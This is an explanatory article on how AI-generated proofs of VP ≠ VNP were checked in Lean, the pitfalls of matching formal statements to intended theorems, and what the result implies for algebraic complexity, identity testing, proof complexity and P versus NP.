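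A tool called Comparator automates these checks. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, it takes one file containing the statement to prove, usually with `sorry` as its proof, and another containing the actual proof. It checks that the statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also run a second kernel, nanoda, which is written in a different programming language. The main kernel has had at least one bug that could let a false theorem through, and a separately written kernel is unlikely to have the same bug.

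### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it cannot check whether that statement is what the writer intended.

Suppose a file defines a prime number as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, and omits the usual requirement that it be greater than 1. Lean will then accept a proof that 1 is prime. Every step of the proof is correct, but the definition of "prime" is wrong.

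In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small files to test how well automated checks catch such problems. One file is legitimate, one makes 1 prime, and the other five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven compile. The list of axioms exposes two of the misleading files, and rerunning the kernel exposes a third, which had skipped it. The other three use misleading definitions or types. They pass every automated check, including the second kernel, and can be caught only by reading the definitions.

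Many mistakes in a statement make it false, so no proof of it can pass Lean's check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version for all natural numbers is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The more dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Lower bounds are vulnerable to them, because a definition of "circuit" that is too narrow leaves fewer circuits to rule out. If the definition omitted addition, a circuit could produce only single products such as 3xy, and no circuit could compute even the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix. The claim that every circuit for the permanent has more than a million steps would then be true but worthless, because there would be no such circuits.

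One can guard against this by proving easy facts with the same definitions. For example, if the definition of a circuit left out addition, one could not prove that the permanent has a circuit, perhaps using Ryser's formula, or that the determinant has a small one.

### Stating the lower bound

A formal version of either company's lower bound needs definitions of the permanent, of a circuit and of its size.

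Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines the permanent. For each permutation σ, the definition multiplies the entries in row σ(i) and column i, then adds up the products. The formula given earlier used row i and column σ(i), but it adds up the same products in a different order. Mathlib also has polynomials in any number of variables, so each entry of the matrix can be a separate variable.

A circuit can be a finite list in which each item is a variable, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier items. Its size is the number of sums and products. The circuit for (x + y)⁴ then becomes

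1. x
2. y
3. item 1 + item 2
4. item 3 × item 3
5. item 4 × item 4

and has size 3. The last item must equal the permanent as a polynomial. Having the same values is not enough in a finite field. In the field with the three numbers 0, 1 and 2, for example, x³ and x always have the same value, since 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, but they are different polynomials. The two companies' files may organize these definitions differently, but a faithful statement needs all of this information in some form.

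The order of the phrases matters too. In Anthropic's theorem, the bound 2^(c · (log m)^(4/3)) must hold for all large m with the same constant c. If the formal statement allowed a different c for each m, it would be almost trivial. Choosing c = 1/(log m)^(4/3) would make the bound 2, and any circuit for a permanent with at least two rows has more than two steps.

The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which Anthropic's paper uses in characteristic 2, is also easy to define incorrectly, because Mathlib's definition of a cycle allows some points to stay where they are. With three points, five permutations are cycles in this sense, but only two of them visit every point. The other three swap two points and leave the third alone. A correct definition must therefore add the condition that no point stays in place.

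A person can look for all of these mistakes without reading the proof, because the definitions should take up only a page or two. Other famous statements take much more work to check. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and other code beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions.

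### Why circuits are easier than Turing machines

Complexity theorists usually describe computation with Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Fortnow explained in *Complexity and Lean* (October 2026) that results about these machines can be surprisingly hard to formalize.

His example is a proof by Clemens Lautemann about programs that use random bits and rarely give a wrong answer. Let A(x, r) be true if the program accepts the input x when its random bits are r. Lautemann showed that the correct answer is yes exactly when there are strings z₁, …, zₘ such that, for every string y, at least one of

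A(x, z₁ ⊕ y), …, A(x, zₘ ⊕ y)

is true. Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

Fortnow found that the probabilistic part of the proof is not too hard for Claude to formalize. But a Lean proof must include details that a paper would leave out. For example, one step requires nᵏ < 2ⁿ, which is true for long inputs but can fail for short ones. For k = 3, it fails when n is from 2 to 9, so these cases need a separate argument.

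The main difficulty is proving formally that if a machine can compute A in polynomial time, then a machine can also evaluate the whole list above in polynomial time. Fortnow left this out when he presented the proof in 2025 because it is so obvious. A formal proof has to construct the second machine and bound its running time, which is very complicated even though the machine only compares bits and combines the results.

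Alan Cobham described polynomial-time computation without machines, by building functions from a few basic ones according to fixed rules. His rules work through the digits of one number at a time, but ⊕ needs the digits of two numbers together. To define ⊕ with them, Fortnow needed four helper functions and a counter added only to track the position in both numbers.

The same kind of step is easy for arithmetic circuits. Suppose a polynomial g in n variables has a circuit of size s, and we want to compute the product

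g(x + z₁) · g(x + z₂) · … · g(x + zₖ)

where each zᵢ is a list of n constants to add to the variables. Each factor takes n additions and s further steps, and multiplying the factors together takes k − 1 more. The whole circuit therefore has size k(n + s) + k − 1. With n = 10, s = 100 and k = 3, that is 332 steps. The proof only has to put the circuits next to each other and count.

VP ≠ VNP is therefore easier to state and work with in Lean than a comparable result about Turing machines. But results about Turing machines can also be proved in Lean. In an update to his post, Fortnow noted that OpenAI had released a Lean proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that random bits do not let machines with very little memory solve more yes-or-no problems.

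### The two formalizations

Anthropic's formalization contains about 73,000 lines of Lean 4 in 324 files. Faisal reports that a second checker also runs automatically in the company's online repository. Only AI readers had judged whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. According to the README, which introduces the files, this match is not machine-checked.

OpenAI's formalization has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元. It covers the lower bound for exact circuits but not the stronger result for border circuits, which is proved only in the paper. VP and VNP are defined with exact circuits, so the part that Lean checked is enough to separate them.

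| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the paper | 70 pages | About 30 pages |
| Length of the Lean version | About 73,000 lines | About 440,000 lines |
| Lines of Lean per page of the paper | About 1,000 | About 15,000 |

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow guesses that it is very large in theoretical computer science, particularly in complexity theory. If a printed page has 50 lines, the factor is about 20 for Anthropic's proof and nearly 300 for OpenAI's.

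新智元 does not explain why OpenAI's paper, the shorter of the two, has the longer formalization. Broader theorems cannot be the reason, since the paper covers fewer fields and its Lean version leaves out border circuits.

One likely reason is that a paper can cite a theorem in one line, while a formalization must include its proof unless Mathlib or another library already contains it. Anthropic makes this point about Fermat's Last Theorem, noting that only a tiny fraction of mathematics has been formalized. A short paper that relies on many outside results can therefore need a long formalization. Claude's longer paper may also spell out more of its argument, which would leave fewer gaps to fill in Lean.

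Differences in style could also matter, because two correct Lean proofs of the same fact can have very different lengths depending on the tactics. The `decide` tactic can prove 2 + 2 = 4 in one word because the kernel does the calculation, but a proof that writes out each step is longer. Code that the final theorem does not use also adds to the count. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a proof is or how thoroughly Lean has checked it.

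### Checks from outside

The two companies were the first to report that Lean accepted their proofs. On November 25, Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) said that people still had to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture and to read the paper. A day later, 张 wrote that no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand. Neither account mentions anyone outside the companies rebuilding the Lean files.

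In a rebuild, someone downloads the files, compiles them on another computer and inspects the output. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents a rebuild of that proof, including the list of axioms and the results from two independently written kernels.

Size can make a rebuild difficult. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. In a first-hand account in the Xena post, an attempt to compile it quickly ran out of memory, and a later one succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided. OpenAI's VP ≠ VNP formalization is about one thirtieth as long as the Fermat proof, and Anthropic's is less than one hundredth as long.

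### Mismatches that matter and mismatches that don't

Skepticism about AI-written Lean proofs was common before November 23. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, discussed them in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He worried that someone might translate a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean would verify a different theorem than the one intended. He was not worried about bugs in Lean. He also mentioned a paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalization does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language.

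The October papers show that a paper's Lean code may not cover its main theorem. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code have code that does not state the main theorem. One of them proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never presented the code as a proof of the main theorem. However, OpenAI later withdrew three of the October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

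OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow algorithms for certain problems must be, has a similar gap. Its Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out. The article also quotes Anthropic's paper on the hypothesis, which says that AI models compared the paper's Lean proof with the printed one.

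In all these cases, the question is which theorem Lean has verified. It matters much less whether the Lean proof follows the same steps as the printed one. If the Lean proof establishes the same statement in a different way, the statement is still proved, although the printed argument may contain an error that Lean never checked. Unused code matters even less. The kernel checks the final theorem and everything it depends on, so deleting an unused result would not affect the proof.

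On November 24, Aaronson wrote that Lean had certified both VP ≠ VNP proofs to a higher standard than mathematicians normally expect of a journal article. He predicted that some people would still reject them over unused code or slight deviations from the papers. He said he would be happy to hear from experts about real technical problems, but had no patience left for other objections.

A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now assumes any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because both companies have repeatedly backed up their results with Lean. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about unused code and small differences between proofs. A wrong definition would be a real technical problem, but an expert could check the definitions for VP ≠ VNP by reading a few pages.

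Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, raised a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), ten days before the proofs appeared. He believes results that Lean has verified but regards this belief as an appeal to authority. In his view, he knows a theorem is true only once he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Aaronson would not treat that as a reason to withhold belief, but agrees that understanding is a separate task and expects it could take years.

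## What follows in algebraic complexity

The new theorems bear directly on the permanent's determinantal complexity, the smallest m for which the permanent of an n × n matrix A equals the determinant of an m × m matrix whose entries are linear expressions in the entries of A, plus constants.

### The permanent needs a large determinant

Such a matrix B gives a circuit for the permanent in two stages. The first computes the entries of B. Each entry combines at most n² variables, which takes at most n² multiplications and n² additions, so all m² entries take at most 2n²m² operations. The determinant of B has degree at most m and the permanent has degree n, so m is at least n, and the first stage takes at most 2m⁴ operations. The second stage computes the determinant of B with Berkowitz's method in about m⁴ operations, so the whole circuit has size about 3m⁴.

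By Claude's theorem, 3m⁴ must exceed 2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)). Taking the fourth root divides the exponent by 4, so m must be at least about

2^((c/4) · (log n)^(4/3))

Aaronson states this corollary as m ≥ exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). A faster way to compute determinants would improve only the constant.

The older bound was m ≥ n²/2, and OpenAI's September 2026 preprint raised it to order n³. Both are polynomial, so the new bound exceeds them by any power of n, but only when n is very large. With c = 1, it passes n²/2 at about n = 2^512 and n³ at n = 2^1728. The table shows the smallest possible m under Claude's bound and under OpenAI's stronger bound of November 24, exp(Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²)), with both constants set to 1 before taking the fourth root.

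| Rows n | Determinant size from Claude's bound | Determinant size from OpenAI's later bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | n | n^0.4 |
| 2^1,000 | n^2.5 | n^2.5 |
| 2^1,000,000 | n^25 | n^629 |

In the first row, neither result improves even on n²/2. The older bounds are still useful at such sizes, and their constants are explicit or nearly explicit.

Formulas are a special kind of circuit, so the permanent also needs formulas of superpolynomial size. The best previous lower bound on their size was n⁴/log n.

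### Limits of determinants

The border versions of the new theorems also settle Mulmuley and Sohoni's conjecture, which allows limits of determinants. Suppose that z^(m−n) times the permanent, where z is the extra variable that matches the degrees, is a limit of determinants of m × m matrices with linear entries. Setting z = 1 leaves the permanent and turns the matrix entries into linear expressions plus constants. The coefficients depend on ε, and the determinant approaches the permanent as ε approaches 0. Running the two-stage circuit on these matrices gives a border circuit of size about 3m⁴ for the permanent. Claude's bound covers border circuits, so m must again be at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which proves the conjecture in the form that asks for superpolynomial m.

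Limits can add polynomials to a class, so a bound for exact circuits would not have been enough. For example, *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (2026) constructs an explicit polynomial with integer coefficients that algebraic branching programs of width w and degree d can approximate but not compute. These programs compute a polynomial by multiplying matrices with linear entries, where w is the size of the matrices and d is the degree of the output.

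It is not known whether geometric complexity theory's own method, comparing how often representations occur, could have proved this separation. That method might still help prove larger bounds.

The paper on branching programs shows another difference between the determinant and the permanent. It translates questions about limits into questions about semigroups of matrices, and studies the quotients formed by treating some matrices as equal. The quotient is finite for the determinant's set together with its limits, and infinite for the permanent's. This structural difference does not by itself give a lower bound on m.

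### Complete, easy and in between

VP ≠ VNP implies that the determinant is not complete for VNP, because otherwise every family in VNP would have polynomial-size circuits. Before November, researchers knew only that nobody had proved it complete. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) had examined why no proof had been found, and identified a property that completeness proofs use and that the permanent has but the determinant lacks.

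Anthropic's theorem covers every field, so the permanent is not complete in characteristic 2 either, where it equals the determinant.

The separation also implies that some families in VNP are neither in VP nor VNP-complete. Bürgisser proved in 1999 that such intermediate families exist if VP ≠ VNP, which is now a theorem. Richard Ladner had proved the corresponding result for P and NP in 1975, also on the assumption that the classes differ.

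The theorem also gives lower bounds for other polynomials through reductions already developed for other purposes. One is in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), by Nikolai Chukhin and colleagues, which derives circuit lower bounds from tests for zero polynomials. The reduction starts with a q × q grid of bits, in which the 1s mark steps between q points. A small Boolean circuit can check that each row and column contains exactly one 1 and that following the steps from point 1 visits all q points. The grids that pass correspond to the tours in the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. The paper encodes this check in a family of polynomials called Z, so that replacing the variables of Z with 0, 1 or new variables produces the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial.

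If Z had polynomial-size circuits with integer constants, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial would have polynomial-size circuits over every field. Anthropic's theorem rules this out, so Z has no such circuits. The reduction increases the problem size only polynomially, so the same lower bound holds for Z, with a smaller constant.

### Quasipolynomial circuits remain possible

A function is quasipolynomial if it is at most 2^((log n)^k) for some fixed k and all large n. For k = 1 this bound is n, and for k = 2 it is n^(log n). The lower bounds of November 23 and OpenAI's later one are quasipolynomial, and none of them rules out circuits of size n^(log n) for the permanent.

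Valiant's extended hypothesis is that the permanent has no circuits of quasipolynomial size. This is in some ways a more natural statement than VP ≠ VNP, because it does not depend on whether one uses circuits, formulas or determinants. A circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree n can be converted into a formula by first making it shallow, and the formula has size at most about

2^(C · log n · log s)

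for some constant C, when s is at least n. If s is 2^((log n)^k), this is 2^(C · (log n)^(k+1)), which is still quasipolynomial. A formula in turn gives a determinant of about its own size, and a determinant gives a circuit. So if one of the three has quasipolynomial size, all of them do.

The same conversion loses too much at polynomial size, so the old plan to prove VP ≠ VNP through determinants required showing that m exceeds n^(c log n) for every constant c. This is still unproved, and the new proofs give a smaller bound on m.

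The gap above quasipolynomial size is much wider. The best known circuits for the permanent have size about 2ⁿ, and so does Grenet's determinant. The lack of smaller circuits is now weaker evidence that 2ⁿ is close to optimal, because similar guesses about other problems have recently failed. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis with algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, that take time 2^(o(n)), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* attributes related speedups to decompositions with plus and minus signs and to the reuse of intermediate results, both of which arithmetic circuits can use. None of these results gives a faster method for the permanent.

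The same paper connects algorithms for 3-SAT to lower bounds in the other direction. Zhou's bounds for polynomials that take one variable from each of k groups left a gap between exponents of order √k and k/√(log k). The larger exponent is correct if a geometric assumption called "no ports" holds. In characteristic zero, that assumption follows from a weaker version of the exponential time hypothesis. This version says that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) for any fixed δ between 0 and 1. The refutation of the original hypothesis does not refute the weaker one. Even if the weaker one is true, the resulting bound is for fixed k and large n, so it would not directly give an exponential bound for the permanent.

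### Testing for zero without randomness

Hard polynomials are useful for identity testing, the task of deciding whether a given circuit computes the zero polynomial. Multiplying out shows that the circuit for (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² does, but for a large circuit this may produce exponentially many terms.

The task is easy with random numbers. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which Fortnow cites for this purpose, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at no more than a fraction d/M of the points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to M. If d is 100 and M is 10,000, a nonzero polynomial is zero at a random point at most 1 percent of the time, and at all of ten independently chosen points with probability at most 10⁻²⁰.

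Nobody knows an equally fast method without randomness. The obvious deterministic method is to try d + 1 values for each of the n variables, in every combination. A nonzero polynomial cannot be zero at all these points, but there are (d + 1)ⁿ of them.

Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed in 2003 how to use a hard polynomial, such as the N × N permanent, to reduce the number of variables in a circuit. For a circuit with n variables, they choose n sets of N² variables from a pool of new variables, so that any two sets share at most about log n of them. They then replace each of the circuit's variables with the permanent of its corresponding set. This leaves only the variables in the pool, which needs at most about N⁴ of them.

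A zero polynomial stays zero after this replacement, but a nonzero polynomial might become zero. If it did, then replacing the variables one at a time would reach a step at which the polynomial changes from nonzero to zero. At that step, the permanent is a solution of a polynomial equation in the variable being replaced. One can fix all the pool variables outside the current set without making the equation trivial. Each of the other permanents then depends on at most about log n variables, so it has at most about n terms and can be computed by a small circuit. The equation therefore has a small circuit too. A theorem of Erich Kaltofen turns a small circuit for an equation into a small circuit for its solution, here the permanent. If N is large enough that the permanent has no circuit of that size, this is a contradiction, so the nonzero polynomial must stay nonzero.

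What this gives for the new bounds is an inference from Kabanets and Impagliazzo's argument. The permanent must need more than a fixed power of n operations, so by Claude's bound (log N)^(4/3) must be at least a constant times log n. This makes N equal to 2^(O((log n)^(3/4))), and the size of the pool has the same form. Trying all combinations of values for the pool then takes time

2^(2^(O((log n)^(3/4))))

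for circuits over the rational numbers with polynomial size and degree. The time needed to compute the permanents with Ryser's formula fits within this bound too.

That is still far from polynomial, but it is less than 2^(n^δ) for every fixed δ > 0 once n is large. With all constants set to 1, the pool has 2^(4 · (log n)^(3/4)) variables. At n = 2^256 this equals n, so the method saves nothing. At n = 2^10,000 it is n^0.4. The test works for all large n because the lower bound holds for all large N. If the bound held only at rare sizes, the test would work only at some sizes.

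OpenAI's later bound reduces the inner exponent from order (log n)^(3/4) to order √(log n) · log log n. A lower bound of 2^(N^δ) for some fixed δ > 0 would make N a fixed power of log n, so the test would run in quasipolynomial time.

Kabanets and Impagliazzo are better known for a result in the opposite direction. They proved that if a fast deterministic test exists, then the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, or NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time, has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, or both. Many took this as a sign that such a test would be very hard to find. The lower bound for the permanent is now a theorem, so the implication no longer yields anything new. Finding a fast test may still be hard, but this result is no longer a reason to think so.

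### Checking a value is also hard

Some functions are easier to check than to compute. For example, finding two factors of a large number may be slow, but checking them only takes a quick multiplication. One might hope that a claimed value of the permanent is also easier to check than to compute.

The Blum–Shub–Smale model makes this precise for real numbers. A machine in this model stores real numbers exactly, and in one step it can add, multiply, divide or compare two of them. Unlike an arithmetic circuit, it can choose its next step based on a comparison.

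Suppose that such a machine takes a matrix A and a number b and decides in T steps whether b is the permanent of A. If, on a correct pair, every comparison that depends on the input were between two different numbers, a tiny change to b would leave the outcomes the same, and the machine would also accept a wrong value. So for every correct pair, the machine must compute some expression in A and b that is zero at that pair but not at every input. There are finitely many such expressions, and one of them must be a multiple of b − perm(A).

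That expression has a circuit of about T steps, but repeated squaring could give it a very high degree, which makes it hard to recover an exact circuit for the factor b − perm(A). Bürgisser proved in 2004 that in characteristic zero the factor still has a small border circuit. Setting b to zero and changing the sign gives a border circuit for the permanent whose size is polynomial in T and n. Because the November bounds cover border circuits, T must be superpolynomial, so checking a value of the permanent is hard for these machines too.

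PAR_ℝ contains the problems that exponentially many processors can solve in polynomial time, which is enough to add up all the terms of a permanent. By the argument above, it is larger than P_ℝ, the class of problems one machine can solve in polynomial time. *bss-permanent-separations*, a mostly AI-written project by samueleverett01 with a Lean formalization, goes further and uses the permanent to separate PAR_ℝ from NP_ℝ, where the machine only has to verify a proposed solution given as a list of real numbers. It also separates PAR_ℝ from Σ₂^ℝ, which adds a second round in which the answer must hold for every possible list, and from another class, BIP_ℝ.

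### Limits on algebraic proofs

Proof complexity is the study of how long a proof must be in a given system. In the Ideal Proof System, or IPS, which Grochow and Toniann Pitassi introduced in 2014, a proof shows that a set of equations has no common solution. For example, x = 0 and xy − 1 = 0 cannot both hold. Multiplying the first left side by y and subtracting the second gives xy − (xy − 1) = 1, but this combination would equal 0 at any common solution, so they have none. In general, an IPS proof is an arithmetic circuit that combines the equations into the number 1, and its length is the size of the circuit.

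Grochow and Pitassi proved that if some family of unsatisfiable logical formulas has no polynomial-size IPS proofs, then VP ≠ VNP. Proving such a lower bound was therefore at least as hard as proving Valiant's conjecture. In *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas*, Santhanam and Tzameret (2024) constructed a sequence of formulas that has no polynomial-size IPS proofs exactly when VP ≠ VNP. Since VP ≠ VNP is now a theorem, this sequence has no polynomial-size IPS proofs.

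One can write the claim that the permanent has no small circuits as a logical formula, and then write a second formula stating that IPS has no short proof of the first. According to *Efficient adversaries* (2026), Santhanam and Tzameret showed that IPS has no short proof of the second formula, which leaves open whether IPS has a short proof of the first.

*Efficient adversaries* also notes that the result covers only infinitely many input lengths, so IPS might still have short proofs at an infinite and dense set of other lengths. The November bounds hold at every large size, which is more than Santhanam and Tzameret assumed. That may help extend the result to the other lengths, but someone would have to rework their argument to find out.

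### New uses of the tools

VP contains the class of families with polynomial-size formulas and a larger class of families that are determinants of polynomial size. VP ≠ VNP does not show whether these two classes differ from each other or from VP. On November 24, OpenAI released *Paths, trees and grids separate Valiant's hierarchy*, a manuscript that Zhou lists among the recent separations of Valiant's classes. A state sum on a path is a product of matrices, and small determinants can express such products.

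The geometric measures behind the proofs have also led to a result about quantum computing. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate quantum circuits built from a limited set of operations, which produce stabilizer states. More powerful circuits also need other states. One way to simulate these circuits is to write the other states as sums of stabilizer states, and the number of terms required is called the stabilizer rank. In a manuscript dated November 25, Jack Ryan proved that the exact stabilizer rank of n copies of a non-stabilizer state of one quantum bit grows exponentially with n. Yinchen Liu and Zhou posted exponential lower bounds of the same kind a day later. The computation needed for exact simulation by this method therefore grows exponentially, although approximate simulation could need less.

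## What the proofs do and do not say about P versus NP

VP ≠ VNP leaves P versus NP open. As far as anyone knows, P could still equal NP, because ordinary computers can perform operations on numbers that arithmetic circuits cannot.

### Finding, checking and counting

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where quick means polynomial time. Fortnow's example, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. To find such a group, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. (In the formal problem, the size of the group is part of the input. If it were fixed at 300, trying every group among n users would take about n³⁰⁰ steps, which is technically polynomial.)

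The corresponding #P problem is to count such groups. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does, and it may be much harder. Fortnow cites a theorem by Seinosuke Toda about the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP whose questions alternate between "is there" and "for every". Toda proved that a fast method for #P, or just for the permanent of matrices of zeros and ones, would give a fast method for every problem in the hierarchy.

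Boolean circuits are made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Like arithmetic circuits, they are non-uniform, meaning that each input length can have its own circuit. Every problem in P has Boolean circuits of polynomial size, so a proof that some NP problem has no such circuits would also prove P ≠ NP.

### What bits make possible

A Boolean circuit receives a number as a string of bits, so it can read the number's digits, which an arithmetic circuit cannot do. The difference can be enormous. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 10. If we write the rows as 1 + 2y and 3 + 4y and set y = 100, they become 201 and 403, and their product is 81,003. Split into pairs of digits from the right, this is 8, 10, 03, and the middle pair is the permanent.

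The trick works because (1 + 2y)(3 + 4y) = 3 + 10y + 8y², and the powers of 100 keep the three coefficients in separate digits. For larger matrices of whole numbers, the method is to multiply the columns by 1, B, B³, B⁷ and so on, where B is a large enough power of 10, then add up each row and multiply the row sums together. The products that use every column once all land in the same block of digits, and no others do. With 30 rows this takes about 1,800 additions and multiplications and one step to read off the block, compared with about 970 billion operations for Ryser's formula.

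This program is slow because the final number has more than 16 billion blocks of digits, and a Boolean circuit needs gates for all of them. But the November theorems do not rule out a faster program that uses a similar trick, because they apply only to circuits that add and multiply.

Programs can already compute some information about the permanent quickly. For whole-number matrices, the permanent and the determinant differ by an even number, so they have the same last bit. Valiant showed in 1979 how to find the last k bits of the permanent in polynomial time for any fixed k. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized polynomial-time method that estimates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within any chosen percentage. This does not conflict with the new lower bounds for border circuits, because a border circuit has to approximate the polynomial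 itself, whereas the randomized method approximates the permanent of one matrix at a time.

Converting Boolean circuits into arithmetic ones is not enough to transfer the lower bound. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is x + y − xy. Converting a small Boolean circuit for the permanent this way gives a small arithmetic circuit that has the right value on every matrix of zeros and ones, but it may compute a different polynomial. For example, the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. The polynomial a²d + b³c has the same value whenever the entries are 0 or 1, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. VP ≠ VNP rules out small arithmetic circuits for the permanent, but not for every polynomial that agrees with it on zeros and ones.

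### The Boolean counterpart

The closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is the statement that #P functions have no polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth O((log n)²). It differs from P ≠ NP in two ways. It concerns #P because VNP is closer to #P than to NP. It also limits depth because, as Fortnow explains, VP circuits need only depth O((log n)²), while polynomial-size Boolean circuits in general might need far more layers. For n = 1,000, (log n)² is about 100.

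This statement is weaker than the claim that NP has no polynomial-size circuits, because it concerns harder problems and shallower circuits. Fortnow notes that proving it would still be a major separation of complexity classes. VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this weaker statement, because a shallow Boolean circuit could also exploit special properties of bits.

Fortnow compares Boolean and arithmetic circuits by how hard it is to tell whether a circuit ever outputs true or a nonzero value, respectively. For Boolean circuits, this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete even for an AND of ORs. For arithmetic circuits, evaluating at random points is enough, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

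For example, "x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₁₀₀" is true for only one of 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so random guessing would almost certainly miss it. That setting is easy to find by inspection, but a more complicated formula can have a single solution that is not obvious. The corresponding polynomial, x₁x₂…x₁₀₀, is nonzero whenever none of its variables is zero, so any positive numbers give a nonzero value. More generally, a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is nonzero at most points chosen at random from a large enough range.

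### The implication that runs the other way

A proof of the circuit version of P ≠ NP would have implied VP ≠ VNP, as Naru News notes. Bürgisser proved this implication in 2000. He needed no extra assumption for finite fields, but in characteristic zero he assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

The proof shows that if the permanent had small arithmetic circuits, then NP problems would have small Boolean circuits. In characteristic zero, a small arithmetic circuit for the permanent can be used to count the solutions of an NP problem. A Boolean circuit cannot carry out this calculation directly, because the arithmetic circuit's constants may be complex numbers with infinitely many digits and repeated multiplication can make intermediate results enormous.

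Working with remainders modulo a prime p solves both problems. Every intermediate result is then less than p. The permanent of an n × n matrix of zeros and ones is at most n!, so if p is larger than n!, the remainder is the permanent itself. For a 30 × 30 matrix, a prime of about 110 bits is large enough.

The difficulty is showing that a suitable prime p exists. Suppose the arithmetic circuit uses the constant √2. Modulo 7, the number 3 can replace it, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. Modulo 5, no number can replace it, because squares leave only the remainders 0, 1 and 4. In general, the constants solve a system of polynomial equations expressing that the circuit computes the permanent, and this system must also have a solution modulo p. The prime can have only polynomially many bits, or the Boolean circuit would be too large. Given such a prime, one can build p and the replacement constants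 into the Boolean circuit. The circuits are non-uniform, so no efficient method for finding these numbers is needed.

### Which Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the primes are distributed. A number field consists of the rational numbers together with the solutions of some polynomial equations, and each number field has a similar function, called its Dedekind zeta function. The zeros of this function control how often those equations have solutions modulo a prime. Bürgisser's argument depends on information about the Dedekind zeta functions of all the fields that a circuit's constants might generate.

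According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude announced on November 20, 2026, establishes the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. This covers the field generated by √2, but not the one generated by the cube root of 2. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the general statement the Extended Riemann Hypothesis and describes it as the next target.

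*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, November 29, 2026) proves the hypothesis for two large families of number fields. One consists of the totally real fields, whose embeddings in the complex numbers all lie in the real numbers, and the other consists of certain extensions of these, called CM fields. The field generated by the cube root of 2 belongs to neither family, because x³ = 2 has one real solution and two non-real ones.

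An earlier, weaker theorem may be more useful here. In October, Thorner (2026) proved in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* that no Dedekind zeta function has a zero with real part greater than 1 − 1/6000. The full Riemann hypothesis for these functions would lower this bound to 1/2.

Thorner's result appears to be enough to remove the assumption from Bürgisser's theorem, by the usual estimate for counting primes. The expected number of suitable primes up to x exceeds the possible error once x^δ is larger than about 2^(nᵏ), where k is fixed and δ is the distance from 1 to the edge of the region that may contain zeros. The prime then needs about nᵏ/δ bits. This is 2nᵏ bits under the full hypothesis, where δ is 1/2, and 6,000nᵏ bits with Thorner's result, which is still polynomial in n.

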